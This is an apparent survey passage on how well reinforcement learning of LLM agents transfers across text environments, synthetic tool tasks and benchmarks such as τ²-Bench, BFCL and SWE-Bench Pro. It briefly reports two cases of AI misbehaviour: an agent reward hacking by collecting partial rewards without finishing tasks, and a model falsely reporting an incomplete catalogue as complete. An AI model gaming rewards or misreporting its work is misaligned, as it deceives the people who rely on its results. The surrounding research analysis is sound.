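In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO, with eight rollouts per task. They trained each agent in one of five environments and then tested it in all five. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, they used SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items through text commands; and BabyAI, where it moves around a grid of rooms to find or carry objects.

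The agents attempted each test task eight times. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average scores out of 100. Scores in the training environment are in bold. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, so their scores are not success rates.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
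| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Let $S_{ij}$ be the score in environment $j$ after training in environment $i$, and $S_{0j}$ the score there before training. The average gains in held-in and held-out environments are

$$G_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i}\left(S_{ii} - S_{0i}\right), \qquad G_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(S_{ij} - S_{0j}\right)$$

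The larger model gains 41.5 points held-in and 3.4 points held-out, so about 8% of the gain carries over. The smaller model gains 50.7 and 3.3 points, so about 7% carries over.

Fifteen of the larger model's 20 held-out scores rose, but BabyAI accounts for more than 60% of the total improvement. Agents trained in other environments gained an average of 10.6 points on BabyAI, while held-out gains on the other four environments averaged 1.7 points. BabyAI is the only one of the five that lists the valid actions at every step, so an agent needs to know little about it in advance.

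The average held-out change was close to zero in SearchQA and a loss of 1.4 points in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict rules and sparse feedback. ALFWorld answers every invalid command with the message that nothing happens, which doesn't help the agent find out what it did wrong.

### The best and the worst transfer

Training in SearchQA raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, the largest gain in the table for an environment the model had not trained in. The smaller model gained 7.7 points. In one example, the untrained model pastes the whole shopping request into the search box, gets many irrelevant products and buys one from the wrong category. The agent trained in SearchQA searches for the key details, picks out the relevant facts from the long results page and buys the right item.

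Training in WebShop, by contrast, added only about 2 points in SearchQA. An agent there often has to recover from a failed search by making its query more specific. Xi and colleagues show an agent trained in ALFWorld that instead repeats nearly the same search until it fails.

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that transfer can be much stronger in one direction than the other. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in each of six negotiation and scheduling environments and tested it in all of them. Training in one environment improved the model's performance in those with a similar structure, and training in an environment with several issues to bargain over improved it in nearly all the others. Training in an environment whose structure no other shared did not improve performance elsewhere.

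The worst result in the table is also in WebShop, where training in BabyAI lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the list of valid actions that BabyAI gives the agent. They argue that the agent comes to depend on this list and then fails in environments where it has to work out the possible actions itself.

The smaller model's results don't fit this explanation well. Dependence on the list should have hurt both models in WebShop, but the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training in BabyAI. Its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. The tables don't show how much the scores vary between repeated training runs, so part of the difference could be chance.

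A more direct test would keep the task and change only the commands. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes such a test for agents trained by imitation. The harness replaces each command with a synonym, such as "find" for "search", explains the new commands in the prompt and rejects the old ones. The change should make an agent fail only if it has memorised the command names instead of learning the task.

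Xi and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to sort the agents' errors into eight types. In WebShop, contradictions such as forgetting an earlier result or repeating a finished step made up 4.3% of errors for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Agents generalised much better within one environment. The team split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them, and trained agents on only one kind. The table gives this model's scores on the hard test tasks.

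| Environment | No RL | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

On average, training on easy tasks raised scores on hard tasks by 39.7 points, and training on hard tasks raised them by 45.0. About 88% of the gain therefore carried over from easy tasks to hard ones, compared with 8% from one environment to another.

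Agents also became more efficient. After the smaller model trained on easy BabyAI tasks, its average attempt fell from 10.8 turns to 4.2. Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, which they say gives the best results in most cases. In their table, this order has the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

### Several environments in a row

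Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs of the five environments. They report that these agents kept most of what they learned in the first environment and did at least as well in the second as agents trained only there.

Training in a second environment lowered scores in the first by only 2.0 points on average. An agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, scored 86.3 in WebShop, compared with 86.5 before the switch. The largest loss was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA.

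The second part is overstated. The agents' final scores in the second environment averaged 2.3 points lower than those of agents trained only there, and were higher in only five of the 20 pairs. The agents still did well at both tasks. By contrast, in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, a model trained on math with RL lost nearly all ability to learn a second task.

Across all pairs, training in two environments raised scores in the other three by an average of only 3.8 points over the untrained model, compared with 3.4 points after training in one. The order could matter a great deal. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6, while the reverse order gave 25.0.

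The team also mixed the tasks of all five environments in a single training run. The final scores were comparable to those from training in five stages, although long sequences led to more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Mixing is an obvious choice for a developer who knows where the agent will work, but it doesn't measure transfer because no environment is held out.

*RL's Razor* (2025) offers a reason why RL preserves earlier skills. In its experiments, the model forgot more the further training moved it from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. RL moved the model less than SFT did to reach the same score on that task.

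The paper then compared four training methods on science questions to find out why. Two trained the model on its own current answers and two on a fixed set of answers. In each pair, one method also used wrong answers and the other did not. Both methods that used the model's own answers changed the model less, so the source of the answers mattered more than whether the method used wrong ones. A model that learns from its own attempts reinforces what it already does some of the time.

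*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting with SFT than with RL. One might expect the opposite, because RL tends to concentrate probability on a few good kinds of answer, which could erase the others. In a simplified mathematical model, SFT forgot less when the starting model had only one kind of answer, but RL forgot less when it had several, which is probably closer to a real language model.

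### Falling scores in Meta's study

Liu and colleagues at Meta used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and SciWorld. In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box to a target square on a 6-by-6 grid without getting it stuck against a wall. SciWorld simulates a laboratory, where one task is to find out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity and put it in a blue or an orange box accordingly.

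The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so further training could hardly have lowered its scores there. The team therefore prepared two starting models. They trained V1 with 20 steps of RL in WebShop. They trained V2 with SFT, mostly on expert recordings from SciWorld, with smaller amounts of V1's rollouts from ALFWorld and WebShop.

Each starting model then trained for 150 steps of RL in one environment. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the last four saved versions from each of three runs. It omits SciWorld for the agents trained from V1 because they almost never succeeded there.

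| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | No further RL | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| V1 | ALFWorld | **73.0** | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| V1 | WebShop | 10.8 | **58.0** | 12.8 | – |
| V1 | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | **48.5** | – |
| V2 | No RL after SFT | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| V2 | ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| V2 | WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
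| V2 | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| V2 | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Agents trained from V2 gained an average of 36.3 points in the environment they trained in, but all 12 of their scores in other environments fell, by an average of 4.4 points. For agents trained from V1, four of the six scores in other environments fell and two rose slightly, for an average loss of 9.5 points.

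### Long observations and difficult plans

Liu and colleagues found two properties of the training environment that were associated with smaller losses. The first is the richness of the observed state, which is the amount of text the agent has to read before it acts, measured in characters. The second is planning difficulty, which is how hard it is to put together a long series of actions. They measured this by the average number of steps in V2's attempts, counting every failure as 50 steps. The table lists these measures beside the average loss in the other three environments, calculated from the V2 results.

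| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |

Training in Sokoban or SciWorld reduced performance in other environments the least. Sokoban has the longest states and the most difficult planning, while SciWorld has medium-length states and planning that is nearly as difficult. ALFWorld has short states, and WebShop requires less planning because the agent mostly checks products one after another.

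In SciWorld, the agent trained in Sokoban scored 13.0% and the one trained in ALFWorld only 10.0%. This is surprising because Sokoban is an abstract puzzle, while ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve finding and handling objects in rooms. Surface similarity was therefore a poor guide to transfer. V2 had scored 18.0% in SciWorld before training, so Sokoban training lowered its score, only by less than ALFWorld training did, although the paper describes Sokoban as enabling strong generalisation to SciWorld.

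Agents trained in Sokoban and SciWorld might also have forgotten less because they had learned less. To check this, the team doubled the training in Sokoban to 300 steps. The gain in Sokoban rose to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's 60.6, and the average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points. That loss was still smaller than ALFWorld's 6.7, so the amount learned explains only part of the difference.

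The measure of planning difficulty has a weakness. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and its successful attempts take $\ell$ steps on average, the measure is

$$\bar{L} = p\,\ell + 50\,(1-p)$$

V2 solved only 14.1% of Sokoban tasks, so failures alone contribute about 43 of the 44 steps, and the measure mostly reflects how often the model fails. A puzzle with a short solution that the model rarely finds would appear to need a long plan. Character counts are also a rough measure of information, since much of the paper's example of a Sokoban state consists of fixed rules and wall coordinates. With only four environments, other properties could explain the ranking equally well, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

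### Cracked mugs and false advertisements

The evidence that a property of an environment matters is stronger if changing that property also changes the result. Planning difficulty is hard to change without changing the task, so Liu and colleagues made the states longer instead by adding details irrelevant to the goal, a technique they call state randomisation. In ALFWorld, the agent might read about a cracked mug near the sink. In WebShop, it saw made-up advertisements and unsuitable products, and in Sokoban, rubble behind a wall it could not pass. The actions, goals and rewards stayed the same.

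The team did this for the three environments other than SciWorld, which gives 15 comparisons between agents trained with and without the extra details. Agents trained with the details scored higher in other environments in 11 comparisons, lower in three and the same in one. The average improvement was 2.8 points, about 40% of the 6.8 points lost through ordinary training in the same comparisons. Both groups learned the tasks they were trained on about equally well.

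The largest gain from state randomisation was in WebShop, where the agent trained from V1 in Sokoban scored 24.8% instead of 15.0%. But randomisation mostly reduced the drops in score caused by RL, and only one of the 15 scores ended above its level before RL. That was V2's score in ALFWorld, which rose from 21.9% to 25.8% of tasks solved after training in WebShop with the extra details.

The experiment shows that practice with irrelevant text helps an agent in other environments, presumably because the agent learns to pick out what matters. It is weaker evidence that training in environments with naturally long states transfers better, since a long state may contain facts the agent needs. Adding too little irrelevant text had no visible effect, and adding too much made the task hard to learn.

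In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a related method for supervised training. They found that tool-using agents trained with either SFT or RL performed worse when the requests, tools or observations changed.

### Imitation before RL and thinking before acting

Comparing the two starting models also shows how SFT affects what an agent later forgets. The SFT data for V2 covered ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. The table gives the average change in points after RL in a different environment, using only the tests run on both models.

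| Tested in | From V1 | From V2 |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld and WebShop (in the SFT data) | −14.7 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban (not in the SFT data) | +0.9 | −4.7 |

SFT protected the skills it covered but left the other one more vulnerable. The finding about the uncovered skill is less certain because the Sokoban row averages only two results per model. V1 generated the ALFWorld and WebShop rollouts in the SFT data, and the team kept the failed ones. Practising in an environment may therefore be enough to protect a skill, even without better examples to imitate.

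Reasoning step by step before each action also helped agents outside their training environments. When Liu and colleagues removed this reasoning from both training and testing, 13 of 17 held-out scores fell, and the average over all 17 dropped by 6.1 points. The WebShop score of the V2 agent trained in ALFWorld fell from 30.5% to 1.0%.

Thinking sometimes hurt performance in the training environment. Without it, the V2 agent trained in Sokoban solved about 75% of the puzzles instead of 50%, but its ALFWorld score was 9.2% instead of 20.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent that acts without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only where it trained. The comparison doesn't include the starting models' scores without thinking, so some of the ALFWorld gap may have existed before RL.

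### Why one study finds gains and the other losses

Both studies trained agents in ALFWorld and tested them in WebShop. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 5.7 points on WebShop, while V1 lost 19.2 and V2 lost 7.8. Since the environments were the same in these tests, the choice of environments can't explain the whole disagreement between the studies.

The starting models probably explain much of the difference. Xi and colleagues started from general models with no training in any of the five environments. V1 had just been trained in WebShop, and three of the four environments were in V2's SFT data. So in many of the losses at Meta, the model was forgetting something it had recently learned. After training in ALFWorld, V1's WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.2%, which was still above the original Llama model's score of close to zero.

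*lmgame-Bench* (2025) supports this reading. It trained Qwen2.5-7B in Sokoban without any earlier practice in WebShop, and the model's WebShop score rose from 7.0 to 19.1. At Meta, V1's WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0 after training in Sokoban. The two agents finished fairly close together despite their different starting scores.

The effect of training on other tasks also depends on the base model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 math problems. Both improved at math, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

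Cheng and colleagues explain such results with a simplified model, which first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose that training favours a set of strategies $\mathcal{S}$ and that the strategies in $\mathcal{M}$ work on a new task. If $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities, the trained model chooses a working strategy with probability

$$\frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{M})}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S})}$$

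Say the original model chooses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and training favours A and B. On a new task that only B solves, the chance of success rises from 30% to $30/80 = 37.5\%$. On a task that only C solves, it falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore help on one task and hurt on another, and the size of the effect depends on the original model's probabilities. The formula applies to an idealised model at the end of training, and real models don't lose the other strategies as completely.

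The prompts also differed. Liu and colleagues listed the permitted actions in all four environments, while Xi and colleagues listed them only in BabyAI. Some of the gains Xi and colleagues found may therefore come from learning basics such as how to write valid commands, which the Llama agents had less need to learn. Partial credit could have a similar effect, because an agent that learns to finish its purchase scores some points even if it buys the wrong colour, whereas Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes.

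Both studies used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in small simulated worlds, and usually trained them in one environment at a time. Companies train much larger models on many kinds of tasks together, and transfer may be stronger under those conditions.

### From games to mathematics

A few experiments have tested whether training on a game helps with other kinds of tasks. In *lmgame-Bench*, training on Sokoban raised scores on related planning puzzles about stacking blocks, with one type rising from 9.0 to 29.5. It did not help with grade-school math (89.5 before, 89.0 after), and it lowered the score for writing database queries from 25.0 to 17.5. Training on a small version of Tetris produced much the same pattern.

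*SPIRAL* (2025) had more success with two-player zero-sum games. The model played against itself, so its opponent improved along with it. Its scores on eight reasoning tests rose by up to 10%, and the paper reports gains for four models from the Qwen and Llama families. RL in these games also worked better than SFT on 25,000 expert rollouts. Both the games and the opponents differed from those in *lmgame-Bench*, so it is unclear which made the skills transfer.

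## Training on synthetic tool tasks and testing on other benchmarks

Agents trained in one small text world gained little or nothing in others. Training in hundreds of environments might carry over better, but few real services would let an agent practise with thousands of bookings and refunds. Developers therefore have language models write the environments, including the data, tools, tasks and checkers. Agents trained on these synthetic tasks usually improve on tests with unfamiliar tools. The gains range from less than 1 point to about 25 and tend to be larger when the training tasks resemble the test.

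### Tests of tool use

In these tests, a tool is a function that the agent calls by name, such as one that looks up a booking. Four tests come up repeatedly:

- The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) checks whether a model picks the right function and fills in its arguments correctly, both in single requests and in longer conversations.
- τ²-Bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to ask for missing details before it changes anything.
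- Toolathlon has long tasks that combine several applications, in areas such as office work, finance and shopping.
- MCP-Universe connects the agent to real services for maps, financial data, browsing and web search.

### How DeepSeek generates tasks and checkers

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 85,000 agent tasks to train the model it describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Most were search tasks and software repairs with real tools. Another 4,417 were general tasks in 1,827 synthetic environments. To build each environment, an agent works through these steps:

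1. It receives a category, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It finds or generates data and stores them in a database.
2. It writes tools for these data, such as a function that lists all hotels in a city.
3. It writes a simple task, a solution and a checking program. The solution may call the tools but may not read the database directly, so the task must be solvable with the tools alone. If the checker rejects the solution, the agent revises one or the other.
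4. It makes the task harder in stages, updating the solution and checker each time and adding tools if necessary.

In one task, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou that doesn't repeat any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but a program can quickly check a finished plan.

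DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This removes tasks with broken checkers and tasks that are too hard for the model. The remaining tasks were still difficult. On a sample of 50, an earlier model, V3.2-Exp, solved 12% in a single attempt and GPT-5 solved 62%.

### What DeepSeek's comparison leaves open

To test whether training on these tasks generalizes, DeepSeek ran RL on its model after SFT, using only the synthetic general tasks and with long reasoning switched off. Scores rose substantially on τ²-Bench, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, another test with MCP tools, even though none of the environments in these tests had appeared in the RL training. V3.2-Exp, whose RL on agent tasks had covered only search and code, did not improve on the same tests.

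DeepSeek concludes that RL on code and search isn't enough, but the two models it compares differ in more than their RL tasks, because V3.2-Exp is a separate model with its own earlier training. A controlled comparison would start from one SFT model and run the same amount of RL on each kind of task. The synthetic tasks also resemble the benchmarks more than software repair does, because in both the agent calls purpose-built functions that read or change stored data. This similarity could explain the result just as well as the breadth of the tasks could.

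Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) contains evidence against DeepSeek's conclusion. Xiaomi found that large-scale RL on coding tasks also improved the model's performance on other agent tasks, math and general reasoning. But the training environments also included web development and general tool use, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from code alone.

### Agent World Model: 526 invented apps

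DeepSeek did not release its environments. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, Agent World Model, and both its environments and its generator are public. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 invents 1,000 apps and writes ten tasks for each. It then designs the database the tasks need, fills it with sample records and writes the tools, about 35 per app. If the code fails to run, GPT-5 is given the error message and tries again. Every 100 environments cost about $57.

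To score a rollout, a program compares the database before and after, and GPT-5 evaluates the rollout using this comparison. A completed task earns a reward of 1 and a partly completed task earns 0.1. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this combination scored 65.9% on BFCL, compared with 60.0% using the program alone and 55.5% using the language model alone. Programs alone are unreliable here because the environments have flaws. GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74 of 100 sampled environments.

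The team used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models on 3,315 tasks in 526 of the apps. The table gives scores before and after training, in percent.

| Model | BFCL v3 | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9 → 64.5 | 15.8 → 22.6 | 6.2 → 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 → 65.9 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 6.7 → 11.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.3 → 70.2 | 36.7 → 39.0 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine scores rose, but some of the gains are tiny. The MCP-Universe percentages are consistent with a total of 179 tasks, so the three models solved one, eight and seven more tasks than before.

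Most of the improvement on BFCL came from easy requests. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on tasks that need the fewest calls, 15.3 on the middle group and 1.1 on those that need the most. In conversations with several turns, the three models' scores changed by −1.4, +1.1 and +4.9 points. The training thus improved the models' ability to make correct function calls more than their ability to complete long tasks.

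Familiarity with the interface may explain part of the gains. In both training and testing, the agents used every tool through the same two commands, one that lists the available tools and one that calls a tool by name. Only the trained agents had practised with these commands. A fairer comparison would give the original models a few worked examples of them.

When Wang and colleagues trained the smallest model on only 10 apps, its performance fell sharply, probably because it overfitted to them. Its performance improved substantially with 100 apps and improved further with 526.

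### From 363 office tasks to software repair

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested transfer between less similar kinds of work, from office tasks to software engineering. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data and environments and so has a commercial interest in showing that training on its tasks carries over to others.

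The training set has 363 tasks in 27 categories, covering spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsing, file systems and command lines. A successful attempt typically takes 30 to 40 turns. None of the tasks is about software engineering, although practice with files and command lines is useful for that too. A program checks each finished task against a list of criteria.

At first, Qwen3.5-122B fully completed only 16.8% of these tasks in at least one of four attempts. The team therefore began with SFT on 3,000 successful rollouts from a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and then ran RL on the same 363 tasks.

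The RL reward was the share $r_g$ of criteria that the agent met, so partial success counted. Attempts that met fewer than half the criteria also had a minimum reward for effort,

$$r = \max(r_g, e), \qquad e = 0.05\,\min(n, 6) + 0.05\,b + 0.05\,d$$

where $n$ is the number of tool calls, $b$ is 1 if the attempt ended normally, and $d$ is 1 if the agent used more than three different tools. Suppose one attempt meets 1 of 10 criteria and another meets 4, and both earn the full effort score. Each receives 0.40, so RL has no reason to prefer the better one. The minimum encourages a weak agent to keep working and finish, but it hides differences between poor attempts.

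An earlier version of the reward scored parts of a rollout separately. The agent learned to collect rewards for the parts instead of completing the task, an example of reward hacking. The team then dropped that version.

### How much of the improvement could be chance

The trained model improved on 40 held-out office tasks and on all five outside tests. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates before and after training and $n$ is the number of tasks, the standard error of the gain is roughly

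$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

A gain of less than two standard errors could easily be chance. The table gives scores in percent, with gains and standard errors in percentage points. It omits the standard error for BFCL, whose total score is a weighted average of many parts.

| Test | Before | After | Gain | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 40 | 8.5 |
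| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 | 108 | 6.0 |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 | about 300 | 4.0 |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 | – | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 | 731 | 2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 | 89 | 7.5 |

The strongest result is on SWE-Bench Pro, the set of software repairs, where the gain is 2.6 standard errors, or about 42 more tasks solved. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the gain amounts to two or three tasks and is well within the error. (The count of 89 comes from version 2.1 of that test. It also fits the starting score, since 40 of 89 is 44.9%.)

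The formula treats the two models' results as independent. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller. But the formula also ignores differences between training runs, and Surge AI did only one full run. All five outside scores rose. If the tests were independent and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen by chance 1 time in 32, but the tests are not independent because they measure overlapping skills in the same model.

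The gains on the five outside tests average 5.4 points, about 31% of the gain on the held-out office tasks. In the five text environments of Xi and colleagues, about 8% of the gain carried over. The comparison is rough, because the outside tests differ in difficulty and the office gain was measured on only 40 tasks.

Toolathlon is a weaker test of transfer than the other benchmarks because Mehta and colleagues modelled their training tasks on it and reused some of its tools, though none of its tasks. They also considered Toolathlon scores when they chose the starting model and the teacher. On the Surge AI website, the training collection is called "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon".

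### Changes in the agent's behaviour

Mehta and colleagues also compared how the model worked before and after training. On the 731 software repairs, the share of attempts in which the agent ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112. The agent looked things up about as often as before, but the share of retrieved information that was repeated fell from 22.5% to 14.3%.

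The team found similar habits in office work. In one task, the agent had to update a library catalogue. The original model wrote a partial file with 44 books, read the same file back and reported that the catalogue was complete. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both listed the same 347 authors before continuing. This and the other examples come from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they don't show how common the difference is. The figures for software repairs, by contrast, cover all 731 tasks.

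Training on office tasks may help agents repair software by making them check their work more often. However, the share of attempts that included a test rose by about 36 percentage points, while the share of tasks solved rose by about 6.

The source of the new habits is also uncertain. Kimi K2.6 may check its work often, in which case the agent could have learned the habit by imitating it, without any RL. Surge AI reports that two other changes appeared only after RL: the agent began making several independent tool calls at once, and it more reliably produced the file the task asked for. This suggests that RL added something, but Mehta and colleagues did not design the study to show which stage caused the gains on outside tests.

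A later paper, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks using RL without an SFT stage. The model's scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on six outside coding tests, including two that used harnesses absent from training. The combined improvement was statistically significant. RL without imitation can therefore improve performance on tasks outside its training set, but both the training and the tests here involved coding. It is still unknown whether RL on office work alone would improve software repair.

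### Learning a tool on mathematics alone

In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train an agent on math problems, then tested it on other subjects with the same tool. The agent can write Python code, run it and read the output. In chemistry, for example, it can use code to calculate the pressures at which a gas reaction reaches equilibrium.

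The table gives accuracy in percent. GPQA contains expert-level science questions, TheoremQA requires applying theorems, and WebInstruct covers many subjects, including physics, biology, business and philosophy.

| Set-up | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no tool | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to use Python | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL on math with Python | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 |
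| Qwen2.5-32B, no tool | 38.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted to use Python | 35.1 | 42.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RL on math with Python | 46.4 | 57.4 | 82.3 |

Without training, access to Python lowered every score. After RL on math, both models did better with Python than they had without it, even on subjects that were not in the training data. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent learned how to use the tool, independently of mathematical knowledge.

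Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because they did not train a model on the same problems without Python. Practice in reasoning or in giving answers in the expected form could also have raised the scores. Accuracy also improved in philosophy, where running code should rarely help.

Chen and colleagues used a fixed template for thoughts and tool calls, a special command for submitting the answer, and a reward based on both correctness and format. Removing any one of these lowered the smaller model's WebInstruct score from 73.6% to between 60.2% and 64.9%. Without the two-part reward, it scored 60.2%, no better than the untrained model without a tool.

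### Which kind of breadth helps

These four studies suggest that the number of training tasks is a poor measure of breadth. Chen and colleagues trained on a single subject, but the skill carried over to other subjects because the tool and answer format stayed the same. Surge AI's 363 tasks were enough to measurably improve software repair, perhaps because they required planning and checking over many turns. Agent World Model had nine times as many tasks, but they were shorter, and training on them barely helped with the hardest function calls. In DeepSeek's experiment, the useful tasks were also the ones most like the tests.

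Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this idea more directly in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*. They generated 15,096 tasks, each with its own small set of tools, and had a language model simulate both the tools' responses and the user. They also hid important details from the agent. For example, the user might report only that a shop's checkout page is failing, and the agent has to ask to learn that a new version has just gone live. The reward counts the subgoals the agent reaches and the necessary questions it asks.

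The team trained Qwen3-8B with RL on different mixtures of tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, and the BFCL results cover only multi-turn conversations.

| Training tasks | τ²-Bench, airline | τ²-Bench, phone company | τ²-Bench, shop | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Math and search | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Math, search and tools, full instructions | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
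| Math, search and tools, hidden details | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

Training on math and search alone raised the average on τ²-Bench, which tests customer service, from 18.8% to 28.8%. Adding thousands of tasks with new tools left the average almost unchanged, at 28.7%, when those tasks gave complete instructions, but raised it to 43.3% when the agent had to ask for missing details. Customer service depends on asking such questions, and variety in the tools didn't make up for a lack of practice in asking them. Hiding the details made much less difference on BFCL.

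Variety is still useful in itself. Several projects report better results with more environments. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% without training to 38.5% with about 2,000 environments, though gains slowed after 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) had diminishing returns much earlier, between 75 and 85 environments. But more environments usually also mean more tasks, so these results don't separate the effect of variety from that of the number of tasks.

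For *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple trained 849 models of four sizes, varying the numbers of tools, databases and tasks separately. As the amount of training data grew, adding new tools and databases became more effective than adding tasks. *DIVE* (2026) likewise found more benefit from variety than from quantity.

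No study has established how far this can go. In *ToolSpace* (November 2026), training on the full dataset instead of half of it still raised scores on all five tests. As the number of environments increased, scores rose more slowly on a banking test that relies on a narrow set of specialised tools. A developer whose agent will mainly use such tools may therefore gain more from building a few environments like the real one than from adding hundreds of unrelated ones.

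## Terminal agents: what reinforcement learning teaches

Surge AI's agent tested its code about twice as often after training on office tasks. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose a general explanation for such changes. (The lead author is Yihang Yao, not the Shunyu Yao of ReAct.) They argue that a model learns single steps, such as writing a valid search command, before RL begins, and that RL then mainly shapes habits that span several steps, such as looking around first, checking the result and dropping an approach that fails. If so, RL should help with unfamiliar tasks mainly when the model already knows the necessary commands.

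### Tasks at the command line

A terminal agent types commands into a Linux shell, where it can search files, run programs, install software and start servers. Each task has an instruction, a container with the necessary files, and tests that run after the agent stops. In one type of task from Tencent's T1 project, the agent searches hundreds of earlier versions of a program for the change that introduced a bug, fixes the bug and proves that the fix works.

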